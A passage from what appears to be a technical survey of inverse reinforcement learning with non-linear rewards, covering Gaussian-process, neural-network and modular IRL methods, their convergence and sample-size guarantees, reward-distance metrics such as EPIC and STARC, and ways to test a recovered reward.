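GPIRL chooses rewards and relevances together to maximise the log-likelihood of the traces under the soft model plus the log-probability of the rewards and relevances under their priors. The second term penalises complicated rewards, so GPIRL chooses a more complicated reward only if it makes the traces likely enough to offset the penalty. To save computation, the algorithm optimises the rewards of only some states, which Levine and colleagues took from the traces and a random sample, and interpolates the others. The relevances make the objective non-convex, and for one version of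 the covariance Levine and colleagues needed random restarts to find a good solution consistently.

The covariance favors rewards with little interaction between features. For two on/off features with a relevance of 1 each, a pattern in which only one feature matters has about four times the prior variance of the "exactly one of the two" pattern. High relevances remove this preference, but they also make the rewards of different feature combinations almost unrelated, so the observer needs data about each combination separately.

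The main test was "objectworld", a 32-by-32 grid containing coloured objects. The reward is positive in cells that are both within 3 cells of one colour and within 2 cells of another, negative in cells that are only within 3 cells of the first colour, and zero elsewhere. Other colours don't affect the reward. With 16 or more traces of eight steps, GPIRL's rewards led to behaviour as good as the true reward did. Linear maximum entropy IRL and FIRL still did worse. FIRL probably did worse because it assumes an optimal demonstrator, and these traces contained errors.

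The highway results are more revealing, because Levine and colleagues also tested the learned rewards on new stretches of road. The demonstrator drove as fast as possible except near police cars. With on/off features, GPIRL was only slightly better than the other methods on the training roads, but much better on new ones. A linear reward could reproduce most of the driving on a familiar road without linking speed to the police. The experiment gives a reason to fit non-linear rewards even when a linear fit seems adequate on the original traces. Levine and colleagues add that they chose tasks that are hard for linear methods, and that they expect linear methods to do about as well when good features are known.

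Later tests by other groups confirm that GPIRL does well on objectworld, but not that it is better in general. Choi and Kim found that their own method matched GPIRL on objectworld when the demonstrator was optimal, and did better when the demonstrator chose at random a fifth of the time. On the highway, their method did slightly worse than GPIRL. In one objectworld run, it produced 4 features where FIRL produced 21. The first was the correct rule for positive rewards, with a weight of 8.61, and the second was the correct rule for negative ones, with a weight of −11.53. A third feature, with a weight of −7.29, depended partly on a distractor colour. This error is visible in the list of features, but would be much harder to see with a Gaussian process. Choi and Kim also applied the method to 500 trips by ten San Francisco taxis and report high accuracy in predicting the drivers' choices.

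### Neural networks

A neural network can replace the weighted sum without any change to the likelihood. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, obtain the gradient from the chain rule. With β = 1, the derivative for any weight θ in the network is

∂L/∂θ = Σ [observed visits to s − expected visits to s] × ∂r(s)/∂θ

where the sum runs over states. Backpropagation, the standard way to differentiate a network, supplies the last factor. For a linear reward that factor is the feature φ(s), and the formula reduces to the earlier gradient, observed minus expected features.

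Once the states' derivatives are known, modular IRL changes the rewards and runs a complete regression, so it also works with trees and other functions that have no useful derivative. The network instead takes one small step along the gradient of the likelihood, which raises the likelihood if the gradient isn't zero and the step is small enough. The regression may not raise the likelihood, because it can smooth away the change that line 6 made.

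On objectworld, the network needed more traces than GPIRL to learn a good reward, but matched GPIRL once it had them. Wulfmeier and colleagues also built a harder test called Binaryworld. Each cell is randomly blue or red, and a state's nine features are the colours of the cells in the 3-by-3 square around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of those cells are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise.

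Changing a single colour can turn a state with the highest reward into one with the lowest. A Gaussian process treats those two states as similar, so it smooths out the difference between their rewards. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that GPIRL did well on some combinations of colours it had already seen but gave inaccurate rewards for new ones. Choi and Kim's conjunctions also did poorly, since expressing the rule could take as many as 2⁹ = 512 of them. The network, with two hidden layers, recovered the reward accurately.

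A linear reward could also fit this rule exactly if it had the features "four are blue" and "five are blue", because the rule is simple once the blue cells are counted. The network's advantage is that it did not need to be given the count. In a further experiment, Wulfmeier and colleagues gave a five-layer network only the raw map. It approached the performance of the network with ready-made features but needed more traces.

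### Results on "AND" and "XOR"

Vroman tested modular IRL on the "AND" task with between 1 and 625 traces. Modular IRL with a regression tree, a Gaussian process or a neural network learned to act optimally even from a few traces, as did GPIRL. MLIRL scored worse than a random policy because it chose wrongly in the first state. Modular IRL with linear regression behaved randomly because it returned weights of zero, perhaps as a result of the stalling described earlier.

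The tree produced optimal behaviour, but its reward was wrong. It correctly assigned the highest reward to states that are both red and striped, but it also assigned a relatively high reward to white states, whose true reward is no higher than that of states that are only red or only striped. Vroman attributes the error to the white states that the demonstrator passes through on the way to the goal, which had the largest derivatives in the first round.

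In principle, the demonstrator's mistakes could correct this. If white states really were better, the demonstrator would mistakenly go left more often than right or up. With β = 2, the value Vroman used on the 8-by-8 grid, about one in four of the demonstrator's choices in the first state is a mistake, because the slips reduce the benefit of going down. A handful of traces contains few such mistakes, but several hundred should contain enough to reveal the error.

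In the "XOR" task, an agent moves around three rooms on a 4-by-3 grid and can push a block. Six features record which room the agent is in and which room the block is in. The reward is 1 if the agent is in the red room or the block is in the blue room, but not both. With up to 3,125 traces, modular IRL reached optimal performance with either a Gaussian process or a neural network. GPIRL never did better than a random policy.

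This is the main evidence for Vroman's claim that modular IRL learns rewards in cases no earlier method had covered. The result is consistent with GPIRL's prior, which makes "exactly one of the two" the least likely pattern. But the prior can't be the whole explanation, because one of the successful modular versions also used a Gaussian process. There was also no shortage of data. If every cell belongs to one of the three rooms, the features have only nine possible combinations, which 3,125 traces should cover many times over.

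GPIRL scored no better than chance, which also suggests that its search failed. If the rooms are equally large and the starting positions random, a random policy would meet the condition about 44% of the time, and an agent that walks to the red room and leaves the block alone would meet it about 67% of the time. A linear reward is enough to produce the second behaviour, so GPIRL seems to have learned almost nothing. It may have settled on relevances near zero, where the reward is nearly constant. Different starting values or more restarts might have changed the result.

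### How much purpose-built tasks can show

The table of four loops for the "AND" task proves, without any experiment, that sometimes no linear reward can explain the right action. The experiment shows that several practical algorithms find a reward that works, but it can't show how often real problems have the same structure as the "AND" task.

Both tasks are also very small tests of general functions. Red and striped have four combinations and the two locations have nine, so a table of four or nine numbers can represent every possible reward. Such a table is a linear reward with one feature per combination. The fairest comparison would therefore have been with MLIRL using product features, but neither experiment included it. If it had also succeeded, the experiments would show that the original features were inadequate, which is a weaker reason to switch to a new algorithm.

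These comparisons also call for some caution. FIRL beat boosting in a comparison by FIRL's designers, GPIRL beat FIRL on tasks set up by GPIRL's designers, and the network and modular IRL both beat GPIRL on tasks introduced by their own designers. Each result may be sound, but the tasks are not a random sample of the problems an observer might face. The objectworld results are more convincing because two other groups also got good performance from GPIRL there. Modular IRL has no comparable support from these later tests. Wulfmeier and colleagues used the maximum entropy likelihood and left other ways of maximising the likelihood, such as MLIRL's, for future work.

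The strongest evidence that non-linear rewards matter in practice comes from the oldest of these experiments, the one with the robot and the overhead photographs, where people supplied the demonstrations and nobody had designed the reward. That experiment used a margin method, so it supports richer rewards in general but provides little evidence about maximum likelihood in particular. Linear rewards remain the standard way to introduce the likelihood approach. For example, the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents maximum entropy IRL as fitting a single vector of reward parameters by maximum likelihood.

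## Which guarantees carry over to general reward functions

The "AND" task shows that a general reward function can explain behaviour that no linear reward can. But for linear rewards, theorems describe where the search ends, how quickly the error shrinks and which weights the traces determine. These theorems rely on linearity to different degrees, and some still hold without it.

### The expected gradient at the true reward

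Vroman proves that the expected gradient is zero when the fitted policy equals the demonstrator's. Let x(s,a) be the demonstrator's occupancy measure, x(s) its total over actions, and ∂ the derivative with respect to the reward of any one state. For N traces, the expected gradient is

N Σ x(s,a) ∂π(a|s) / π(a|s)

where the sum runs over states and actions. The demonstrator picks action a in state s with probability π*(a|s), so x(s,a) = x(s)π*(a|s). If π = π*, the probabilities cancel and leave

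N Σ x(s) Σ ∂π*(a|s)

where the inner sum runs over actions. The probabilities in each state always add up to 1, so their derivatives add up to 0, and the whole expression is zero.

For example, suppose walkers from start A go round with true probability 0.8, and a small change in the reward raises the model's probability from 0.8 to 0.8 + d. The expected effect on the log-likelihood is 0.8 × d/0.8 − 0.2 × d/0.2 = 0.

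The proof doesn't depend on the form of the reward, so the result carries over unchanged to general rewards. It is a known general property of likelihoods. It requires the demonstrator to follow the fitted model exactly, with the same β and the same backup. It also applies to the gradient averaged over all possible traces. If nine of ten walkers from A happen to go round, the gradient for that sample isn't zero at the true reward.

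A stationary point is one where the gradient is zero, and the true reward may be one of many such points. Every reward that produces the same policy is also stationary, including the true reward plus any constant. Some stationary points don't fit the behaviour. In the earlier example of a walker who may enter a room, suppose the observer records only whether the walker enters. MLIRL's gradient is then zero at θ = −1.28, whatever the true θ is, because the room's value is lowest there.

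The theorem also doesn't imply that gradient ascent will reach the true reward, because it describes only what happens at that reward, not where the search goes from other points. Vroman acknowledges that modular IRL can get trapped in local maxima, and suggests that none appeared in the experiments because the problems were small.

### How the regression step can move or stall the estimate

In modular IRL, a regression program refits the rewards after each gradient step, but Theorem 1 covers only the gradient step. If the program can reproduce the true reward exactly, the true reward is a fixed point of the whole loop. Many regression programs don't reproduce their inputs exactly, because they shrink the fitted values towards zero or merge similar ones to avoid fitting noise.

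Suppose the observer fits a single number, the value gap between going round and going through from start A. The true gap is 1.386, and the program multiplies its input by 0.9. At the true gap, the expected gradient is zero, so the next estimate is 1.25. The estimate keeps falling until the gradient step offsets the shrinkage. With ten walks and a step size α of 0.1, it settles at 0.87, where the model predicts that 70% of walkers go round instead of 80%.

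A smaller step size makes this worse. With α = 0.05, the estimate settles at 0.65 and the prediction falls to 66%, because each gradient step is half as large while the program still removes a tenth of the estimate. In ordinary gradient ascent on a likelihood with a fixed penalty, the step size affects how fast the search goes but not where the maximum is.

The stalling that Vroman observed with few states has a similar cause. Once the program returns the old function, the next round computes the same gradient and the same proposed change. The rejected changes never accumulate, so running more rounds doesn't help. A larger step size might help, as might a program that changes its answer more readily.

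### Convergence to a point where the likelihood is level

The single-loop algorithm of Zeng and colleagues has a convergence guarantee for rewards that are smooth functions of their parameters. They describe it as the first finite-time guarantee for IRL with non-linear rewards. The squared length of the gradient, averaged over K rounds, still shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so bringing this average below ε takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds. Halving the gradient's length means quartering its square, which takes about sixteen times as many rounds.

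The theorem has two assumptions:

- Under any policy, the agent can get from every state to every other, and the influence of its starting state dies away at a geometric rate.
- The derivatives of the reward with respect to its parameters are bounded, and they change at a limited rate as the parameters change.

The six-cell grid fails the first assumption as stated, because an agent that reaches the goal never leaves it. A linear reward with bounded features satisfies the second assumption, but a neural network may not, because its derivatives jump if it has kinks and can grow without limit if its weights can. A regression tree doesn't fit the framework, since its splits have no useful derivative. The theorem also assumes the soft model, so it doesn't cover modular IRL or MLIRL's averaged backup.

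With linear rewards, the log-likelihood is concave, so every stationary point is a global maximum. With general rewards, it may not be concave, so the guarantee no longer includes global optimality. Suppose a demonstrator chooses between positions 0 and 10 on a line. The reward at position z is exp(−(z − θ)²/2), a bell curve centred on the demonstrator's favourite position θ. The true θ is 10, so with β = 1 the demonstrator chooses position 10 about 73% of the time. This reward satisfies the second assumption.

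| Current θ | Predicted probability of choosing 10 | Gradient of the expected log-likelihood, per choice |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.35 | −0.23 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.000009 |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0 |

At θ = 5, the gradient is already tiny, so an algorithm that starts there almost meets its guarantee before taking a step, even though the model predicts a 50/50 choice. From θ = −1, gradient ascent moves left forever, because moving θ away from position 0 makes that position less attractive. Only a start close enough to 10 leads to the true value in a reasonable time, so trying several starting points is important here.

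A stationary point also implies less about behaviour when the reward isn't linear. With a linear reward, the fitted policy matches the demonstrator's expected features and so has the same value under the true reward. With a general reward, the condition becomes

Σ [x(s,a) − x_π(s,a)] ∂r(s,a)/∂θ = 0

for every parameter θ, where x_π is the occupancy measure of the fitted policy. The two policies now match only on the derivatives of the reward at the final parameters. The true reward need not be a weighted sum of those derivatives, so the values may differ.

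The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Zeng and colleagues fitted neural network rewards to a single expert trajectory in each of five robot simulations. With rewards that depended on both state and action, the learned policies achieved 80% to 98% of the expert's score, while copying the expert's actions directly achieved at most 13%. These results show that training could find a good solution with these networks and settings, but they measure behaviour, not the accuracy of the reward. The experiments also used an approximate policy update, whereas the theorem assumes exact soft action values.

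### A sample-size theorem with a missing step

Vroman's Theorem 2 gives the number of traces modular IRL needs for the learned policy's value to be at most ε below the demonstrator's, whatever the true reward, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof follows Abbeel and Ng's analysis of their own algorithm.

It begins with the demonstrator's occupancy measure x, which the observer estimates by averaging discounted visits over m traces. Call the estimate x̂. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded numbers is likely to stray from its expected value. The discounted visits to a state-action pair in one trace lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so for any t > 0

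P((1 − γ)|x̂(s,a) − x(s,a)| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t²m)

With N state-action pairs, the chance that at least one error is this large is at most N times the right-hand side. Vroman sets t = (1 − γ)ε/(3√N), which keeps the length of the whole list of errors within ε/3. Making the total chance of failure at most δ then requires

m ≥ 9N / (2(1 − γ)²ε²) × ln(2N/δ)

The dissertation prints this fraction upside down, as δ/(2N). Its logarithm is then negative, so even zero traces would satisfy the printed condition.

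For an 8-by-8 grid with four actions, which has 64 × 4 = 256 state-action pairs, the corrected bound requires about 1.06 million traces when γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. Much of this comes from bounding the error for each pair separately. The vector Bernstein inequality, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use for average features, bounds the errors together as a single vector and reduces the requirement to about 7,500 traces.

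Both numbers apply only if the observer weights a visit at step t by γ^t. In Vroman's implementation, traces instead end with probability 1 − γ after each step, and all visits count equally. A single trace can then visit a pair more than 1/(1 − γ) times, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly.

The more serious gap comes when the proof turns to the learned policy. The value of a policy is the sum of r(s,a) times its occupancy measure, so the difference in value between two policies is at most

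Σ |r(s,a)| × |difference in occupancy|

Vroman's proof assumes that the demonstrator and the learned policy have similar occupancy measures, but it only shows that the demonstrator's occupancy measure is close to the estimate from the traces. It still needs to show that the learned policy's occupancy measure is close to that estimate. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reduces the corresponding distance between feature expectations. Modular IRL isn't guaranteed to bring the learned policy close to the estimate, because its search may stall or its class of functions may be too simple.

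The "AND" task is a counterexample to the theorem, which is stated for any reward and any small ε. No linear reward makes the right action best in that task, so modular IRL with linear regression can't close the gap in value, however many traces it has.

The last line of the proof also doesn't establish the stated result, because it bounds the gap in value by ε times the sum of the rewards over all state-action pairs, rather than by ε. If every reward on the 8-by-8 grid is 1, that sum is 256, so with ε = 1 the bound is 256, although no policy has a value above 10. Lowering the bound to 1 would require an error of at most 1/256 for each pair. By the same use of Hoeffding's inequality, that takes about 30 million traces, and the learned policy would still have to reproduce the estimated occupancies exactly.

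The corrected first part is valid, and it describes how accurately we can use traces to estimate where the demonstrator goes. It doesn't depend on the class of reward functions, so we can't use it to work out how many more traces a neural network reward needs than a linear one.

### Guarantees that depend on the number of possible behaviours

Such a comparison is possible with a different kind of theorem, whose bound depends on the number of policies the model can produce. Foster and colleagues developed the argument in 2024 for behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the recorded choices without estimating a reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour adapted it to maximum likelihood IRL. Each reward has one soft-optimal policy, so a class of rewards defines a class of policies, and the theorem applies to that class.

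The simplest case is a class with M different policies, one of which is the demonstrator's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the demonstrator's traces and those of the fitted policy is at most

4 ln(2M/δ)/n + 2e

where n is the number of traces and e is the amount by which the fitted average log-likelihood falls short of the highest in the class. For infinite classes, M becomes the number of policies needed to approximate all the others, and the bound gains a term for the error of approximation. The theorem requires neither a linear reward nor a concave likelihood.

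The Binaryworld test of the previous section shows how a richer reward class can increase the number of possible policies. The reward there depends on the colours of nine cells, which have 512 possible patterns. If each pattern can have one of three reward levels, there are 3^512 rewards and at most as many policies. If the observer knows that only the number of blue cells matters, there are ten cases and at most 3^10 policies.

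| What the reward may depend on | Traces that guarantee a squared distance of 0.1, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| The number of blue cells | about 590 |
| The full pattern of colours | about 22,600 |

The squared distance ranges from 0 to 2. At 0.1, the probability of any event in a trace differs by at most 0.31 between the two policies. These numbers of traces are sufficient but may not be necessary, so their ratio is more informative than their size. The sufficient number grows with the logarithm of the number of policies, so fewer than forty times as many traces are enough even for 3^512 possibilities.

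Because of the term 2e, the theorem's full guarantee holds only if the algorithm finds the highest likelihood or comes close. In the two-position example, a search stuck near θ = 5 has e = 0.11, so the bound stays at 0.22 even with unlimited traces. The actual squared distance there is 0.057. For general rewards, the convergence guarantee ensures only a small gradient, which does not imply a small e.

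If no reward in the class explains the demonstrator, the bound also includes four times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator and the comparison policy from the class. More traces don't remove this term. The largest log-ratio of trace probabilities, which appeared in the earlier bound, must be finite.

The guarantees above all concern behaviour. Two rewards that differ by potential shaping lead to the same policy, so they count once in M. Adding such rewards to the class doesn't increase the number of traces needed, but the theorem can't be used to choose between them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove bounds on the error in the weights that fall as 1/n, but only for linear rewards, and they list an extension to general classes as future work.

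They also prove that fitting a policy directly is equivalent to min-max IRL over a particular class of rewards, the scaled logarithms of the policies' choice probabilities. The equivalence holds even when there are finitely many traces and transitions are random. An observer who allows every such reward is therefore doing behavioural cloning. IRL needs less data than behavioural cloning only if the observer knows something that rules out most rewards, as with the number of blue cells.

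### Error bounds for a normalised reward

A bound on the reward itself needs a normalisation, such as GenPQR's condition on the average reward in each state, with averaging weights μ(a|s). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that the error in the resulting reward is at most

√C × [error in Q + (1 + γ√C′/(1 − γ)) × error in log π]

All errors are root mean squares over the state-action pairs the demonstrator visits. C is the largest ratio μ(a|s)/π(a|s), so it is large if the condition relies on an action the demonstrator rarely takes. C′ is C multiplied by two further ratios, which compare the states in the data with the states an agent following μ would visit.

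The choice of condition can greatly change the bound. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the observer fixes the reward of one anchor action that the demonstrator takes only 1% of the time in some state. C is then 100, and even if the states match perfectly, the bound multiplies the error in log π by 910. If the observer instead knows the average reward under the demonstrator's policy, μ equals π. If the traces also come from the demonstrator's long-run behaviour, C and C′ are both 1 and the factor falls to 10. But the observer usually has to estimate those averages from separate records, which adds an error that the bound doesn't include.

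The paper's simulations support this. With 20 actions and 2,500 traces, using an anchor action gave a mean squared reward error of 0.443. Adding 5,000 traces that recorded outcomes but not actions, and using them to fix the average rewards, reduced the error to 0.210. The older DeepPQR had an error of 2.253. The anchor's true reward was zero in this environment, as the anchor methods assumed.

Nearly optimal demonstrators are a problem for general rewards too, because they make log π harder to estimate. If every action has probability at least p, the theorem's error in log π is the classifier's error multiplied by √(2/p). This factor is 14 when p is 1%. If a demonstrator with β = 10 chooses between two actions whose values differ by 1, the less likely action has probability 0.0045% and the factor is 210.

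With standard classification and regression methods, the reward error falls roughly as 1/√n, so the squared error falls as 1/n, as it does for linear weights. GenPQR repeatedly fits a function to its own backed-up values, and if the chosen function class can't represent those values, an error remains that more data doesn't reduce. The paper measures this error by the worst misfit over the whole class, which an observer can rarely calculate for a neural network.

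These bounds are the only ones here that limit the error in a general reward. They apply to the reward that satisfies the chosen condition, so they do not cover the error from choosing the wrong anchor reward.

### How a richer class makes room for shaping

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the earlier results on shaping to continuous states and actions. The only ambiguity they find besides shaping is in the rewards of state-action pairs that the demonstrator reaches with probability zero, because those rewards can change without affecting the traces. A general function of the features may be able to express shaping terms that a linear reward can't.

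Suppose the features in the six-cell grid are "top row", "middle column", "is the goal" and a constant. The chessboard reward, which has no effect on behaviour, is −0.9 at the top left and bottom middle, 1 at the other three cells outside the goal, and 0 at the goal. No weighted sum of these features equals it. To match the reward at the bottom left, top left and bottom middle, the constant must contribute 1 and the weights on "top row" and "middle column" must each be −1.9. The linear reward at the top middle would then be 1 − 1.9 − 1.9 = −2.8 instead of 1.

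Adding the product feature "top row and middle column" with a weight of 3.8 raises the reward of the top middle square to 1, so the features fit the chessboard reward exactly.

| Reward on the six-cell grid | Free numbers | Combinations the traces determine |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in the three features, plus a constant | 4 | 3 |
| Any function of the three features | 5 | 3 |
| Any value for each cell | 6 | 4 |
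| Any value for each cell and move | 13 | 7 |

The fifth free number in the second row does not increase what the traces can determine. A linear fit would give a definite answer here, apart from the constant, but only because it assumes the reward is linear. A general fit leaves one more combination undetermined.

A general reward function isn't always more ambiguous than a linear one. With the original features "is ground", "is a puddle" and "is the goal", only three feature lists occur on the grid, so even a neural network can assign at most three different rewards. A linear reward can express any such assignment, and the traces determine two combinations of the three rewards in both cases. The ambiguity depends on whether the function can use the features to distinguish cells that the shaping terms treat differently. Giving a network map coordinates as inputs can therefore introduce new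 ambiguity.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that an unrestricted reward can explain any policy that gives every action positive probability. The observer therefore loses the warning that a poor fit would give when the demonstrator is short-sighted or mistaken about the environment.

### States that the demonstrator never visited

The identification theorems assume unlimited traces, but real traces miss many states that the demonstrator could have reached. Such a state has fewer observed visits than expected, so the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to its reward is negative. If the state has its own free reward, that reward falls without limit during fitting. If no route leads to a state, the derivative is zero and the reward stays at its starting value.

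A regression model avoids both outcomes by linking unvisited states to visited ones with similar features, so its predictions depend on how it links them. Suppose the traces show that red cells and striped cells are each worth 1 more than white cells, which the observer sets to 0. No cell in this environment is both red and striped, but some cells in the next environment are.

| Model, fitting white = 0, red = 1 and striped = 1 | Reward for red and striped |
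|---|---|
| Linear reward | 2 |
| Gaussian process with relevances of 1 and a prior mean of 0 | 1.21 |
| Regression tree that asks about red first | 1 |
| "Exactly one of the two" | 0 |

All four models fit the recorded behaviour equally well. More traces from the same environment would make the first three numbers more certain but provide no information about the fourth combination. An agent planning with the linear reward would seek out cells that are both red and striped, while one planning with the last reward would have no reason to prefer them to white cells.

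With the Gaussian process, how attractive new cells look also depends on a constant that the traces can't determine. Adding 5 to the rewards of white, red and striped cells changes no recorded choice. But the model pulls predictions for new combinations towards its prior mean of 0, so the predicted reward for cells that are both red and striped becomes 5.44, only 0.44 above white, compared with 1.21 before. An observer can reduce this effect by also fitting the prior mean, but still has to justify assuming that similar features mean similar rewards.

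### Linear and general rewards compared

The entries for linear rewards assume the soft model and known features, and n is the number of traces.

| Guarantee | Linear reward | General reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gradient is zero at the true reward | Yes | Yes, but modular IRL's regression step can still move the estimate |
| The search reaches the highest likelihood | Yes, with unlimited traces or with complete traces and deterministic moves | No; if the reward is smooth in its parameters, the single-loop algorithm reaches a nearly level point |
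| Error in behaviour | Squared distance falls as 1/n, in proportion to the number of weights if moves are deterministic | Squared distance falls as 1/n, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of policies, if the search finds the highest likelihood |
| Error in the reward | Squared error in the determined weights falls as 1/n | GenPQR's squared error falls roughly as 1/n, down to a limit set by the regression class; this needs a correct normalisation and good coverage |
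| What unlimited traces determine | Often everything except a few combinations, which a rank test finds in advance | Only the reward up to any shaping that the class can express |
| Rewards of new feature combinations | Follow from the weights, if the reward really is linear | Depend on the regression model's assumptions |

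## Testing a recovered reward before relying on it

Most guarantees for a fitted reward assume that the demonstrator follows the model, an assumption the observer can partly check. The easiest checks require only the recorded traces, while the most demanding one requires a changed environment.

### Predicting choices left out of the fit

The observer sets some traces aside before fitting, then computes their log-likelihood under the fitted weights. It is best to set aside whole traces, or all the traces of some demonstrators, because choices within one trace tend to resemble each other.

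In the walking example, 8 of 10 walkers from start A and 4 of 10 from start B went round the puddle. The fitted weights give these walks a log-likelihood of −11.73. A cruder model, which gives every walker a 60% chance of going round, scores −13.46. If 7 of 10 new walkers from A and 5 of 10 from B go round, the fitted weights score −13.53 on the new walks, slightly worse than the cruder model, which again scores −13.46.

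A second check is calibration. Among the choices to which the model gave a probability of about 80%, the demonstrator should have made about 80%. The cruder model ignores the length of the detour but still passes this test, since 12 of the 20 original walkers went round. Calibration therefore needs to be checked together with the likelihood, which is higher for a model that correctly distinguishes the two starts.

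Both checks are stronger on choices of a new kind. For a third start with a detour of four ground cells, the fitted weights predict that 62% of walkers go round. If only 20 of 50 do, the gap is 22 percentage points. Sampling error in the 50 walks is about 7 points, and the prediction has a standard error of 12 points because the weights were fitted to just twenty walks. The combined error is about 14 points, so the gap is only 1.6 standard errors. Counting only the sampling error would make it look like a clear failure. If the weights had been fitted to 2,000 walks, the same gap would be about 3 combined standard errors.

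Some errors pass these checks. The observer who mistook an impatient walker for a patient one reproduced the choices at both starts exactly. At the new start, the wrong model predicts 20% go round and the right one predicts 19%, so it would take thousands of walks to detect the mistake. Errors along directions that the traces leave undetermined are even harder to detect, because every reward along those directions has the same held-out likelihood.

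### How far each weight can move

The observer can check how well the traces determine one weight by fixing it at a series of values and refitting all the others each time. The maximized log-likelihood, plotted against the fixed value, is the profile log-likelihood. In large samples, the values where this curve lies within 1.92 of its maximum form a 95% confidence interval.

For the puddle weight in the twenty walks, this interval runs from −9.1 to −0.1, compared with −8.5 to 0.3 for two standard errors either side of the estimate. The profile is lopsided because the likelihood falls slowly as the weight becomes more negative. If a single set of weights makes every recorded action best (separation), the profile levels off on one side and the interval has no end there. For the goal weight, which these walks can't determine, the profile is a horizontal line.

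The bootstrap gives similar information by simulation. The observer draws traces with replacement until there are as many as in the original data, refits the reward, and repeats this many times. If some demonstrators supplied several traces, the observer should resample demonstrators instead of individual traces. About 11% of the samples drawn from the twenty walks are separated, and in those samples both weights diverge to minus infinity. A 95% interval that leaves out 2.5% of the samples at each end therefore has no finite lower limit. Discarding the failed fits would give a finite interval, but it would be too narrow.

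Neither method can detect a wrong model. With enough traces from the impatient walker, both would give a narrow interval around the wrong ground weight.

### Comparing two rewards directly

In a simulation, the true reward is known, but the ordinary distance between it and the recovered reward is misleading for the reasons Arora and Doshi gave. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) add in *STARC* that a reward with very small values is close to its own negative, although the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

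A useful distance should be zero for rewards that differ only by shaping or scale. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that this requires a pseudometric, a distance that can be zero for two things that aren't identical. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed one called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first replaces each reward R with

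C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

where the expectation is over states S and S′ and an action A drawn independently from distributions the observer chooses. Any potential added to R cancels out of C. If ρ is the correlation between the two versions of C over a chosen set of transitions, the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

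For a reward that depends only on the state, C reduces to γ times the difference between the next state's reward and the average reward, so EPIC compares the cells' rewards directly. In the six-cell grid example, we weight all transitions equally and use a true reward with weights of 0 for ground, −2 for the puddle and 1 for the goal.

| Recovered reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | Optimal route on the original grid | Failure after a change |
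|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle weight −12 instead of −2 | 0.17 | Unchanged | Refuses to wade when a wall leaves no other way |
| True reward plus the chessboard reward | 0.46 | Unchanged | Stays on one cell forever once it can stand still |

Both distances are above zero, even though neither error changes the optimal route on the original grid. EPIC doesn't use the transition probabilities, so it picks up differences that matter only in other environments.

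Gleave and colleagues prove that the value lost by planning with the wrong reward is at most

16K‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward and K measures how much more often the optimal policies make some transition than the chosen distribution does. The bound holds in unseen environments, provided that the distribution covers the transitions that occur there. With four actions and equal weighting, K is 144 on our grid. The bound for the first row is then about 3,500, although no two policies on the original grid differ in value by more than about 16. It shows that a distance of zero is safe, but not that 0.17 is.

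Covering every transition has a cost. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates a learned reward on transitions unlike those in its training data, where its values are inaccurate. Skalse and colleagues instead build the environment into the distance. One version of STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) works in three steps:

1. Choose a fixed policy and compute how much better or worse each action is than that policy's average choice.
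2. Divide the resulting table by its length, which removes the scale.
3. Measure the distance between the two tables.

The chessboard reward changes none of the entries in the first step if the agent must keep moving, so its STARC distance on the original grid is zero. If the agent can stand still, the distance is positive. Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC distances bound the worst-case loss from above and below, and that any other distance with both properties agrees with them up to constant factors. They also show that EPIC has neither property under their definition of loss. However, a small STARC distance is reassuring only for the environment in which the observer computed it.

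The true reward is rarely available outside simulations, so Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, since a large cluster of similar rewards is more likely to be right. This works only if the fits have different errors, because ten fits with the same wrong discount factor would also form a tight cluster.

### Why a score in the training environment misleads

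The usual test is to plan with the recovered reward and see how well the resulting policy does. Gleave and colleagues describe how a good reward can fail this test because the planning algorithm did not optimise it properly, and how a bad one can pass because the environment never tests the part that is wrong. Suppose a user prefers A to B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, until A becomes unreachable. It then chooses C over B, although C is the user's last choice.

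Vroman encountered the second problem when testing modular IRL, the version of MLIRL that contains a regression program. Tests of reward models of different complexity in the environment that had produced the traces revealed neither overfitting nor underfitting. Vroman then designed an experiment with new test environments.

Each environment was a 3-by-3 grid with three on/off features. One feature marked the goal, and the other two were distractions, each switched on at random in about half the cells. The demonstrator's reward was 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Each training example was a new random grid and one trace from it. Vroman fitted four models, planned with their rewards on ten further random grids, and averaged the reward collected.

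| Model of the reward | Training examples needed for optimal behaviour |
|---|---|
| Constant | Never succeeds |
| Linear in the three features | 5 |
| Quadratic (products of two features) | At least 25 |
| Cubic (products of three features) | At least 25 |

The figure of 25 is less certain than the others, because Vroman's description of the set-up lists training sets of at most 20 examples. The last two models unsurprisingly gave similar results. Multiplying an on/off feature by itself doesn't change it, so the quadratic model has six different features and the cubic model has only seven.

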